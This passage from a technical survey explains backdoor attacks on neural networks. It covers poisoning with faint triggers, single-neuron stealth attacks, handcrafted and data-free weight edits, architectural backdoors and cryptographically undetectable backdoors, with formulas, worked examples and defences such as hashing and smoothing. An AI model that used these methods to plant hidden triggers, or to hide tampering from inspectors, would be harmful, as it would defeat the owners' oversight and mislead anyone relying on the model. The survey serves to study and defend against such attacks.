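Tilting is harder in modern image networks because the small convolutional filters in their early layers leave few directions to tilt, and flat directions in the later layers are hard to reach through small changes to the image. For these networks, Tanay and colleagues returned to poisoning but chose the trigger by the same principle.

Their trigger was a faint trace of an apple, made by taking a CIFAR-100 photograph and keeping only the part that lies along the lowest-variance directions of the CIFAR-10 training images, which together account for 0.5% of the variance. They set its strength to three times the 99th percentile for clean images along that direction. They repeated this with five apples and trained a separate network for each, labeling every image that contained the signal as the target class.

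The clean network was 95.2% accurate. When half the training images contained the signal, the five poisoned networks averaged 94.9% on clean images and were extremely vulnerable to the signal. The attack remained about as effective with 1% and 0.1% of the images poisoned, and weakened substantially only at 0.01%. In a training set of 50,000 images, 0.1% is 50 images and 0.01% is five.

Tanay and colleagues concluded that poisoning at such rates is a real threat in practice, but their procedure required control over the training run, not just a few bad images on the web. To help the network learn, they began training with the signal at ten times its final strength and reduced it over the first 50 passes through the data. The checkerboard attack described earlier, which like theirs exploits directions in which natural images hardly vary, has since shown that fixed images can be enough, because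 it needs only 20 of them.

These experiments also bear on why ordinary adversarial examples exist. They show that flat directions are enough to make a network vulnerable without any loss of accuracy. A tilted network still classifies clean images by its original features, and the planted ones stay inactive until an attacker uses them. Failure under tiny changes is therefore not proof that a network never understood its images. As Tanay and colleagues point out, that common inference assumes the network classifies clean images by the same features that the perturbation alters. The experiments don't prove that ordinary training exploits flat directions in this way, and the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that many natural perturbations do carry information about the classes.

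### One neuron for one input

A tilted network is vulnerable on almost every image, so an owner who routinely tests it with a gradient attack would notice. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) describes a much narrower change. The attacker adds or replaces a single neuron, and the new neuron activates on one chosen input but not on anything the owner is likely to test.

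The owner keeps a secret validation set of M inputs and checks that the network's outputs on them have not changed. The attacker can edit the network but has never seen this set. All the attacker knows about it is an upper limit on M and an upper limit R on the length of the inputs' feature representations. The attacker can estimate R from a few similar images.

Divide every feature vector by R, so that all the validation inputs have vectors f of length at most 1, and let t be the vector of the attacker's trigger input. The new neuron computes

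a(f) = κ · max(0, f · t − ½(1 + γ)‖t‖²)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the safety margin and κ sets the strength. The neuron measures how far an input's features point in the direction of t and subtracts a threshold. For the trigger itself, f · t equals ‖t‖², which is above the threshold, so the neuron's output is κ · ½(1 − γ)‖t‖². For any input with f · t below γ‖t‖², the expression is negative and the output is exactly zero.

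With γ = 0.9 and a trigger vector of length 1/3, ‖t‖² is 0.1111 and the threshold is 0.1056, so the trigger exceeds the threshold by 0.0056. If κ is 9,000, the neuron adds 50 points to the score of the attacker's chosen class, which is enough to outweigh all the other classes. An input with f · t = 0.08 is below the threshold, so the neuron adds nothing and the classifier's output is exactly the same as before the edit.

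To keep validation inputs from coming too close to t, the attacker picks the direction of t at random. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any vector fixed beforehand. The cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.07 when n is 200. A validation input can activate the neuron only if this cosine exceeds γ‖t‖, which is 0.3 here, more than four standard deviations above the mean of zero.

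After choosing a direction, the attacker needs an image whose feature vector points in that direction. Tyukin and colleagues search for one by gradient descent on the pixels. In a variant of the attack, they start the search from a chosen picture and use the random vector as an offset from that picture's features, so the trigger can resemble an ordinary image.

### How likely the neuron is to stay silent

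The probability that all M validation inputs leave the neuron silent is at least

1 − M · [Γ(n/2) / (2√π · Γ(n/2 + ½))] · (1 − (γδ)²)^((n−1)/2) / (γδ)

where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial, and δ is the length of the random vector that the attacker aims for. The expression after M is an upper limit on the chance that one given input sets off the neuron. Multiplying it by M covers the whole validation set, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

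For n = 200, γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3, the term in square brackets is about 0.0282, the power is 0.91^99.5, or about 0.000084, and γδ is 0.3. Together they give a chance of 0.0000079 per input, or about 1 in 126,000. With 2,500 validation inputs, the attack succeeds with probability at least 0.98. This lower bound falls to 0.80 with 25,000 inputs, 0.21 with 100,000 and zero with about 126,000, though the attack may still succeed at that point.

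An earlier paper, *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020), introduced the attack with a simpler guarantee, 1 − M(1/(2γ))ⁿ. Since γ is below 1, this is useful only if M is smaller than 2ⁿ. In ten dimensions 2ⁿ is 1,024, so the formula gives no guarantee for 2,500 validation inputs. The newer bound does not have this limit, and with δ = 1 and γ = 0.99 it exceeds 0.999 even in ten dimensions. Achieving this requires larger weights, which grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), and a trigger whose features lie at the very edge of the region that contains the validation data.

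The figures above also assume that the attacker can find an image with exactly the right features. Tyukin and colleagues measure the error with α, which is the distance between the features the attacker wanted and those of the image found, divided by δ. The formula above is for α = 0, and the guarantee weakens very fast as α grows. With the same settings and 2,500 validation inputs, their more general bound is 0.956 for α = 0.01 and 0.105 for α = 0.05. For α = 0.10 it is −17, so it gives no guarantee.

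In their experiments with handwritten digits, α was between 0.18 and 0.44. For the first of these attacks, the bound would be negative with as few as ten validation images. The attacks worked anyway, so the theorem explains why such attacks are possible but doesn't predict how often they succeed. Another of their theorems tolerates more inaccuracy and gives a bound of 0.886 where the main one gives −17. It also assumes that the validation features are random and spread out, with no dense clusters. Features in real networks may not meet this condition, since many of them are exactly zero for most images.

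### Stealth attacks on digits and photographs

For the digit experiments, Tyukin and colleagues trained networks on 7,500 MNIST images. They used 99% of a 2,500-image test set as the secret validation set and the remaining 1% to estimate R. In all 20 attempts, an added neuron was silent on every validation image and produced the chosen label for the trigger.

They also replaced an existing neuron, so that the network's design stayed the same. They picked the neuron with the smallest output weights, assuming that removing it would affect the network least, and connected its replacement only to the target class. This succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. The new neuron had not activated on any of the validation images, so the three failures presumably came from removing the old one.

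Large networks usually have neurons to spare. When the attacked layer had 400 neurons, removing the least important one left the classification of every validation image unchanged in more than 90% of cases. When the layer had only 10 neurons, this was still true in more than 60% of cases.

The attack succeeded less often in fewer dimensions, roughly as the theory suggests. When Tyukin and colleagues restricted it to between 32 and 39 feature dimensions, instead of about 120, adding a neuron worked in only 10 of 20 attempts and replacing one worked in 8. Doubling δ to 2/3 brought the successes back to 20 and 17.

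The CIFAR-10 experiment used a network with 87.56% accuracy and a validation set of 1,000 images. The added neuron succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, and in the other seven at least one validation image activated it. The attacked layer has 128 features, but on average only about nine are non-zero for a given image, so the space the attacker can use is much smaller than it appears. Of the 128 neurons, 85 could be removed one at a time without changing any result on the validation set.

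The CIFAR-10 triggers looked very similar to the pictures they started from, while the digit triggers were visibly distorted. Tyukin and colleagues also showed the 20 digit triggers to the unaltered networks, which still recognised the right digit in 14 cases. The other six triggers caused an error without any tampering, although not necessarily the error the attacker wanted. The attacker finds a trigger by gradient search on the pixels, which can produce an ordinary adversarial example by accident. To check whether an error comes from the planted neuron, the attacker has to run the trigger through both the original and the altered network.

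A stealth attack is also less reusable than a BadNets backdoor, because the planted neuron responds to only one prepared image, whereas a yellow square works on any stop sign. One image is enough to get a particular document or face past a check, for instance, but a second image would need a second trigger and possibly a second neuron.

### Defences against a planted neuron

Tyukin and colleagues propose four defences, three of which follow from their analysis. Developers can make the vulnerable layers narrower and the network deeper, which lowers the dimension of the feature space. They can prune redundant neurons so that an attacker has none to replace. They can also make accurate triggers harder to compute by disguising the network's gradients and adding randomness, though Tyukin and colleagues admit that disguised gradients don't always stop an attacker.

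The fourth defence is to compute a hash of the network, a short fingerprint that changes whenever any weight does, and compare it with the hash of a trusted copy. This is simple and would catch any edit made after the owner obtained the network, but not one the supplier made before delivery.

Tyukin and colleagues didn't test these defences against their attack. Pruning before release doesn't prevent anyone from adding a neuron later. Pruning after delivery seems more promising. The planted neuron never responds to clean inputs, so an owner who removes all such neurons would remove it too. A larger validation set also helps, but the required size grows exponentially with the dimension of the feature space.

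### What other attacks require

Three other attacks also require no poisoned training data, and each uses a fixed trigger that works on any image. They differ from one another, and from tilting and stealth attacks, mainly in what the attacker needs.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Images the attacker needs | What causes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting | Weights of one layer | Enough to find the flat directions | A tiny change computed for each image |
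| Stealth attack | One neuron | A few, to estimate the size of the features | One prepared input |
| Handcrafted weights | Weights in many layers | 50 to 250 | A fixed pattern on any image |
| Data-free edits | One neuron per layer and the output weights | None | A fixed pattern on any image |
| Architectural backdoor | The network's design, not its weights | None | A fixed pattern on any image |

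### Handcrafted weights

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin build a path from the trigger to the target class by hand. The attacker needs full access to the weights but not the original training data. A few similar images, for instance from the web, are enough.

The attacker first switches off neurons one at a time to find those that hardly affect accuracy. From these, the attacker selects those whose activations differ most between clean images and images with the trigger, and increases their input weights until the two sets of activations barely overlap. In convolutional layers, the attacker can also replace a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern, which respond strongly wherever that pattern appears. Finally, the attacker increases the weights that connect the chosen neurons to the target class.

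To protect the backdoor against retraining, the attacker also lowers the neurons' biases, the constants added to their weighted sums, until the neurons' activations on clean images are close to zero. Gradient descent changes a neuron's input weights only when the neuron is active, so retraining on clean images leaves these weights mostly unchanged.

On four image datasets, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Editing a simple network took a few minutes. On CIFAR-10, 50 images were enough for a success rate of 100%, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. After five rounds of retraining on clean images, the success rate was still at least 88% in every case.

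In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, however, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues put a handcrafted backdoor into a network for German traffic signs, and it disappeared after a single round of retraining on Belgian ones. Hong and colleagues retrained on the same task, so the resistance to retraining they report may hold only when the task stays the same. Bober-Irizar and colleagues' copy of the attack was also weaker to begin with. On CIFAR-10, it left the network with 19.6% accuracy on triggered images, while a BadNets backdoor left it with 10.1%, which is what guessing would give.

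Hong and colleagues don't expect a general defence. They compare a network from an untrusted supplier to a compiled program, in which no automatic tool can find every possible piece of malicious code. They suggest that a customer could demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier carried out exactly the agreed training, instead of inspecting the finished network. They add that nobody can yet do this efficiently.

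### Edits that need no data

In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, Cao, Jia and colleagues plant a backdoor without using any images. The attacker chooses one neuron in each layer and links these neurons into a path that only the trigger can activate.

The neuron in the first layer acts as the switch. The attacker sets all its weights to zero except those for a small patch of the image, so the rest of the image has no effect on it. The best trigger sets each pixel in the patch to its highest value where the weight is positive and its lowest value where the weight is negative. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the patch has nine pixels. Six have positive weights that add up to 2.4, and three have negative weights that add up to −1.3. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so the trigger sets the six to 1 and the three to 0, which gives the largest possible weighted sum, 2.4.

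If the attacker sets the bias to −2.3, the trigger produces an activation of 0.1. A uniformly grey patch with values of 0.5 gives 0.55 − 2.3, and a completely white patch gives 1.1 − 2.3. Both results are negative, so the neuron stays inactive. A clean image can activate it only if its patch almost matches the trigger. The neurons in the following layers amplify the signal, and in the last layer it raises the score of the target class and lowers all the others.

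The attack succeeded 100% of the time on every dataset and network that Cao and colleagues tested, and it lowered clean accuracy by less than three percentage points. It also got past six existing defences. Cao and colleagues call the backdoor provably undetectable, but their proofs concern particular detection methods and rest on assumptions about the network. Cryptographic methods of hiding a backdoor are meant to give a much stronger guarantee, that no efficient test can detect it. An owner who knows about Cao and colleagues' attack could look for it directly. In a fully connected network, for example, a first-layer neuron whose weights are zero everywhere outside a small patch would stand out.

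### Backdoors in the architecture

Retraining the network from random weights removes all these edits, but not a backdoor in the network's design. An attacker might make a small addition to the code for a popular type of network, then publish it for others to train on their own data. Bober-Irizar and colleagues limited their attacker to standard building blocks and allowed no influence on the weights.

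They changed AlexNet, an early image network, by adding a connection from the original image to a pooling layer, which condenses the output of the convolutional layers. A fixed calculation on this connection detects the trigger, which in their first version was a white three-by-three-pixel square. With colour values between −1 and 1, the calculation replaces each value v by (eᵛ − 1)¹⁰, so white becomes about 224, mid-grey becomes 0, and black becomes 0.01. It then takes the minimum over each three-by-three region, so only a fully white region gives a large number. The pooling layer adds the result to its normal output, and a large number obscures the information that the later layers use.

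White patches also occur in ordinary photographs, and if the detector fires during training, the network can learn to compensate for its effect. The improved version therefore responds only where white and black pixels occur together in a small region, as in a checkerboard. On CIFAR-10, a different type of network, VGG-11, had a clean accuracy of 81.4% without this detector and 80.2% with it. With the detector, its accuracy on images containing the trigger was 10.0%. Bober-Irizar and colleagues then reset all the weights and trained the network to recognise faces. After this retraining, BadNets and handcrafted backdoors had no effect, but the architectural backdoor again reduced accuracy on triggered images to chance.

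One of the retrained networks classified every triggered face as Will Smith. The attacker hadn't chosen this class, because the attack only disrupts the network and can't control which class it outputs. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also built a version that feeds the detector's output to a single class, and after retraining it produced that class every time. But this version needs an unusual output layer, which a reviewer would notice more easily.

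The design has to give the trigger a path from the input that bypasses the trainable layers. A defender can search for such paths, but reviewers often miss them. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. In the same study, an architectural backdoor's success rate was still 96.2% after complete retraining on ImageNet, while a BadNets backdoor's fell below 2%. Reading the source code isn't always enough, because a tampered compiler can add the branch when it converts the finished network for a particular device.

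Some published models contain structures of this kind. According to Childress and colleagues, the security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face, a large public repository, and flagged 352,000 suspicious issues of all sorts in 51,700 models. Some warnings were for patterns typical of architectural backdoors, including one in a file for a football-playing agent called SoccerTwos. Nobody has publicly shown that any of these structures can be triggered, so Childress and colleagues treat them as suspicious rather than confirmed attacks.

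## Backdoors hidden by cryptography

A defender who knows how a weight edit works can usually write a test for it, and the attacker can then adjust the edit to pass that test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed backdoors that no efficient test can find, including tests nobody has invented yet, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard to solve as experts believe.

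"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier receives a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on applications the firm has never seen and finds it as accurate as promised. But the firm has built in a backdoor that gets any application approved after a tiny change, such as asking for 20,013 instead of 20,000. The firm can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers what to change.

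### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues compare an honest training algorithm, Train, with two algorithms that belong to the attacker. Backdoor takes the place of Train. It returns a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key bk, which is the secret information needed to turn an input into a backdoor input. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

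where the two classes are +1 and −1 and γ is a limit on the perturbation size. The firm runs Backdoor once, and then Activate for each paying customer.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. The share of classifiers that a tester flags may differ between the two groups only by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n grows, where n is a security parameter, such as the length of the key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The tester may know exactly how Backdoor works, but not the key.

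A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs cannot detect it. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because even testers who can see every weight and connection in the classifier cannot detect the backdoor.

Both versions imply that the backdoor barely affects clean accuracy. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so if Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too.

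### A digital signature as the trigger

The first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce it with a simple checksum. They divide the numbers in the input into n groups and choose n secret bits, one for each group. Each bit specifies whether its group must have an odd or even count of non-negative numbers, and the backdoor activates when every group matches its bit. A given input activates it by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input do so by changing the sign of at most one number per group. However, anyone can find the secret bits by reading the network or by working them out from enough backdoor inputs.

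A digital signature solves the second problem. The owner of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check it. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even given valid signatures for many other messages. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

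The attacker treats each input as a string of bits with three parts: w, which is nearly all of it, a single bit y, and a block σ long enough to hold a signature. The attacker generates a pair of keys and builds the verification key into the classifier. If h is the original classifier, the altered one computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To get a loan approved, the firm sets y to 0, signs the message (w, 0) and writes the signature into σ. The check succeeds, and the classifier returns +1. With an n-bit signature, at most n + 1 bits of the input change. An image has room for several hundred spare bits, but a loan form hardly does. A 512-bit signature fits into the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, changing each by at most one brightness level.

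The original and altered classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find such an input without the signing key, a tester would have to forge a signature. Reading the classifier's code doesn't help, because it contains only the public verification key. Accuracy tests and gradient attacks therefore give the same results on both classifiers, however many the tester runs.

Retraining doesn't help much either. The check fails on every input the bank can supply, so its output is constant and the loss usually has no slope with respect to the check's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, which the other two outvote, so every slope is exactly zero. But an owner who tried to retrain such a network would notice that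 nothing changed, which is itself suspicious.

### Why backdoor inputs don't help anyone make more

The signature backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing backdoor inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The formal definition compares an observer who has only the altered classifier with one who can also choose many inputs and receive the backdoor version of each. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second observer has practically no better chance than the first of producing a new adversarial example of any kind. The definition compares observers because the original classifier may have ordinary adversarial examples, which both can look for.

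The proof is that a new backdoor input from the second observer would contain a new valid signature, which would be a forgery. Any adversarial example this observer finds must therefore be an ordinary one. The first observer could have found it just as well by generating a new pair of keys, putting the new verification key into the classifier and making practice backdoor inputs with the new signing key. In the bank example, a customer who bought a thousand cleaned profiles still couldn't clean the next one. Goldwasser and colleagues list this dependence on a secret key as one of four differences between backdoor inputs and natural adversarial examples.

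The construction doesn't hide the signature check. An engineer who reads the network may find the verifier next to the classifier and remove it, or keep the verification key and use it to recognise backdoor inputs as they arrive. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the check for some signature schemes fits into a four-layer network, so adding it needn't make a deep network deeper. They couldn't prove that this hides the check, and they left open whether a backdoor can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

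### Tampering only with the random numbers

Their second construction does achieve white-box undetectability, for a type of network called random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer, whose units compute

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The entries of the vector gᵢ come from a standard normal distribution, and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training leaves both fixed and fits only the output weights wᵢ. The predicted class is the sign of Σ wᵢφᵢ(x). The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the source of the random vectors gᵢ.

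The attacker chooses a secret vector bk and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · bk is very close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. Otherwise, the vectors look like normal random noise. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the vectors lie in thin parallel layers. Activate adds bk to the input, which shifts every cosine by a whole number of cycles plus half a cycle and so reverses its sign.

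For example, take two units with output weights of 0.8 and 0.6:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| g · x + b, in cycles | 0.10 | 0.30 | |
| Cosine before | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.46 |
| g · bk | 3.5 | −1.5 | |
| New position, in cycles | 3.60 | −1.20 | |
| Cosine after | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.46 |

The sum changes sign, which changes the class. The products are only approximately half-integers, so an input extremely close to the boundary might not change class. Goldwasser and colleagues exclude such inputs by assumption.

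A tester with all the weights would see the layers by looking along bk, but there are far too many directions to try them all. The security proof relies on two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to estimate the length of the shortest vector between grid points, and the other is to find a full set of short vectors that point in independent directions. Both allow approximate answers. An efficient test for the backdoor would give an efficient quantum algorithm for solving both problems on any lattice. If at least one of them has no such algorithm, as the proof assumes, then no efficient test exists, even for a tester who also has the training data.

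The proof is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as d, the number of values in an input, grows without limit. The key has about d^(1/c) non-zero entries and a length of 2d^(1/(2c)), where the attacker chooses the constant c. With d = 3,072 and c = 2, that is about 55 entries and a length of 15. The underlying lattice problem has only about 55 dimensions, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is hard at that size. A shift of length 15 is also large for this kind of network. In a random direction, it would typically move each cosine by about 15 cycles and scramble the features even in an untampered network. Unlike a random shift, the key reverses all the features together, which gives the attacker a predictable result.

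The backdoor's main weakness is that the attacker adds the same key to every input. A customer who has both the original and the cleaned profile can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it to clean anyone's profile. The bank could get the key the same way and use it to prove the tampering, since the key's products with the gᵢ would all be close to half-integers.

Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero. They regard both backdoors as proofs of concept. Developers usually start from random weights and then train every layer, and it is an open question whether such a backdoor would survive that training.

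### New attacks on lattices in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than earlier methods as the lattices grow. It exploits the algebraic structure of module lattices, which underlie several US encryption and signature standards. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that designers use structured lattices because they are more efficient, and that the most practical earlier attacks made essentially no use of that structure.

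The assumption behind the random-features backdoor appears safe. It concerns arbitrary lattices, most of which lack this structure, so an algorithm that works only on a special family doesn't refute it. The new algorithm also doesn't run in polynomial time. For lattices built from a fixed number of components of size n, it takes about n^(log n) steps, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who reviewed the work, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the same collection strengthened the theoretical case for them. CIRG doesn't discuss backdoors, but its findings, if anything, make the assumption a little more credible.

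An attacker who builds a signature backdoor could choose a scheme based on module lattices, which the new algorithm affects. But according to CIRG, breaking even the smallest versions of the current standards with that algorithm would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The attacker could also choose a signature scheme that doesn't use lattices.

### What this means for certifying robustness

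Suppose a training algorithm always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. Someone with an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm could produce classifiers in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish the two kinds. An efficient certifier would therefore approve both kinds about equally often, so it could avoid approving the backdoored classifiers only by rejecting nearly all the robust ones.

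The signature backdoor works with any training algorithm, but it defeats only certifiers that treat the classifier as a black box. The random-features backdoor also defeats certifiers that read the weights, but it applies to a family of networks that has ordinary adversarial examples even without the backdoor. Neither result rules out a certifier that runs for an impractically long time.

Márk Jelasity's group tested the idea on practical image networks. In *Hiding Needles in a Haystack*, Berta, Danner and colleagues built a network that passes current robustness tests even though the attacker can change its classification of any image. They considered only tests that search for adversarial examples, not complete verifiers, which can prove that none exist near a given image but don't yet scale to large networks.

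Berta and colleagues took a network that was already robust and left it unchanged. They attached a second network that looks for a secret greyscale picture S hidden in the image. To prepare a backdoor input, a hiding network embeds S in the image, and a clipping step keeps the change within a fixed perturbation limit. The attached network contains a matching revealing network, which extracts a picture S′ and computes the squared error ‖S − S′‖². A switch P is 1 if the error is at most τ − 1 and 0 if it is at least τ, where τ is a threshold. The scores for the classes are then

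(1 − P) · original scores + P · shifted scores

where the shifted scores give each class the score of its neighbour, so the classifier outputs the next class on the list.

On a clean image, the error is far above the threshold, so P is exactly zero and stays zero under small changes. The loss therefore has the same slope as it would for the robust network alone, and a gradient attack does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker might have to upload images through an app that compresses them, so Berta and colleagues also used training to make the hidden pictures survive fairly strong JPEG compression. They tested the design on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with state-of-the-art attacks, and it appeared robust.

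This backdoor has no cryptographic proof behind it. The network has to store S to compare it with S′, so anyone who reads the network can copy the key, whereas a signature verifier stores nothing that helps to forge a signature. Berta and colleagues deliberately left out defenders who inspect the network's design. They also left out distillation, in which the owner trains a fresh network to imitate the suspect one, although they acknowledge that it is a very strong way to remove backdoors.

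### Closer to networks in use

Goldwasser and colleagues ran no experiments, but later work has moved their constructions closer to real networks. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature version into image classifiers. The attacker writes a short text, the image's correct label and a signature of both into the lowest bits of chosen pixels. A decoder reads them, and if the signature is valid, the program swaps the predicted class's score with another class's.

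The verifier runs beside the classifier and doesn't touch its weights, so the classifier can be any modern network. But this also means the backdoor is hidden only from users who can't look inside the system, such as customers of an online service. Ordinary JPEG compression would probably destroy the signature, because the lowest bits are easily changed. Ngo and colleagues also propose the mechanism for legitimate uses, such as letting owners prove that a stolen model is theirs.

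In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) aimed for white-box undetectability in already trained networks. Their attacker designs a trigger, a faint pattern that can be added to any image, then edits the fully connected layers at the end of the network. In each of these layers, the attacker picks a few neurons and adds multiples of a secret vector to their input weights, so that the trigger's signal passes from layer to layer and reaches the target class. The vector is sparse, with at most 22 non-zero entries in a layer with 512 inputs. The attacker then hides the change by adding Gaussian noise to the edited weights.

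The proof relies on Sparse PCA, a problem Goldwasser and colleagues had used for their ReLU network. Given a set of random vectors, the task is to decide whether they are plain Gaussian noise or vary slightly more along one unknown sparse direction. Researchers believe this is hard because an efficient solution would also detect small, fully connected groups hidden in random graphs, which no known algorithm does efficiently. The 2026 lattice results don't apply to Sparse PCA because it isn't a lattice problem.

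With random features, a tester knows the distribution of honest weights, but a trained network has no such known distribution. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored network with a copy of the same trained network that has added noise but no secret vector. If the original network's scores are far enough apart, the noisy copy classifies every image as the original does and so counts as clean. The theorem shows that a tester can't distinguish the backdoored network from this noisy copy, but it doesn't show that the backdoored network looks like one without added noise.

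On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a small vision transformer. On this and two other datasets, three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Retraining on clean data weakened the backdoor in only some cases.

Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the guarantee. If the noisy copy classifies images exactly as the original network does, anyone with enough labelled test images could tell it from a backdoored network that is several points less accurate. The theorem is again asymptotic and only requires the tester's advantage to approach zero as the layers grow, so it may guarantee little for layers of this size. Still, this is the closest anyone has come to a provable white-box backdoor in the kinds of image network people use.

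Choudhary and colleagues also describe work by Kalavasis and colleagues that applies to any neural network, including language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can learn how it works. This kind of obfuscation is still too slow for practical use.

### Proving that the training was honest

An owner who can't detect a backdoor can try to prevent it. Hong and colleagues suggested a proof of honest training, which would stop the signature backdoor. But the random-features attacker carries out the agreed training, so the proof must also cover the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this. The customer can supply the numbers, the supplier can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe as long as one server is honest.

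Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The customer must also be able to specify the right training algorithm. A bank that hires a firm for its expertise, and not just its computers, has no agreed procedure to check the firm's work against.

### Averaging over noisy copies

The other option is to disable the backdoor without looking for it. Instead of running the classifier h once on an input x, the owner adds random noise to many copies of x and averages the outputs:

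h_σ(x) = average of h(x + t)

where t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each value and h gives a number between −1 and 1. Two inputs that are close together have almost the same noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

|h_σ(x) − h_σ(x′)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · ‖x − x′‖

The constant e√2 is about 3.84, so if σ is 16 times the perturbation size, the output can change by at most 0.24. This bound holds for every h, even a maliciously designed one, and covers ordinary adversarial examples as well as backdoor inputs. The owner can estimate the average by sampling. By the paper's formula, about 740 copies are enough to come within 0.1 of the true average with 95% confidence, and about 74,000 are enough to come within 0.01.

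Smoothing also blurs the correct answers, which increases the average error by at most 2Lσ√d, where L is the fastest rate at which the correct answer changes as the input changes. This bound is very weak for images with values between 0 and 1. No two such images are more than √d apart, so if the correct answer is −1 for one image and +1 for another, L is at least 2/√d and the bound on the added error is at least 4σ. Keeping that bound below 0.2 requires a σ below 0.05, and the output is then guaranteed to change by at most 0.24 only for perturbations up to about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level in a single colour value. Real networks may tolerate much more noise than this worst case suggests, and Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments in which smoothing did little harm. The limit on how much the output can change doesn't depend on L, so an owner can smooth the classifier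 and then measure whether it is still accurate enough.

An attacker who knows the noise level σ can prepare for the noise. A plain signature fails if a single bit is wrong, so even slight noise disables it. The attacker can instead store the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that the signature can be recovered despite some errors. The attacker can also use larger perturbations than the owner expected. The owner can respond with more noise, but at some point the noise needed to disable the backdoor would make the classifier useless on clean inputs.

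## What gradient attacks find in a classifier that already has a backdoor

Gradient attacks cannot find a signature backdoor because the loss does not slope towards it. However, an untargeted gradient attack, which accepts any wrong label, may happen to move an image towards a backdoor learned from poisoned images, because that backdoor's trigger acts through the same trained weights as every other feature.

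### Wrong labels that gather on the target class

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on a clean network and on a backdoored one. They used untargeted attacks, which raise the loss of the correct label without aiming for any particular wrong one. On the clean network, the wrong labels were spread almost evenly over the ten classes. On the backdoored network, more than 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as the backdoor's target class, although the attack used no information about the trigger or the target.

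Niu and colleagues planted the backdoor with each of the ten classes as its target in turn, and the most common wrong label changed to match each time. The wrong labels also followed the targets when every class had its own target, the next class on the list. They report the same pattern for patch, blended and warped triggers and for SIG, which adds faint stripes to correctly labelled images. It also appeared on German traffic signs and ImageNet photographs, under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, and with more than one attack algorithm.

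They then compared the features output by the last convolutional layer. For each image, they made an adversarial example against the backdoored network, another against the clean network, and a copy with the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the backdoored network's adversarial example to the triggered copy was 0.75 to 0.97 across five types of backdoor, while the distance to the clean network's adversarial example was 1.60 to 2.64. The gap was sometimes smaller on traffic signs, for instance 0.87 against 1.18 with a BadNets trigger.

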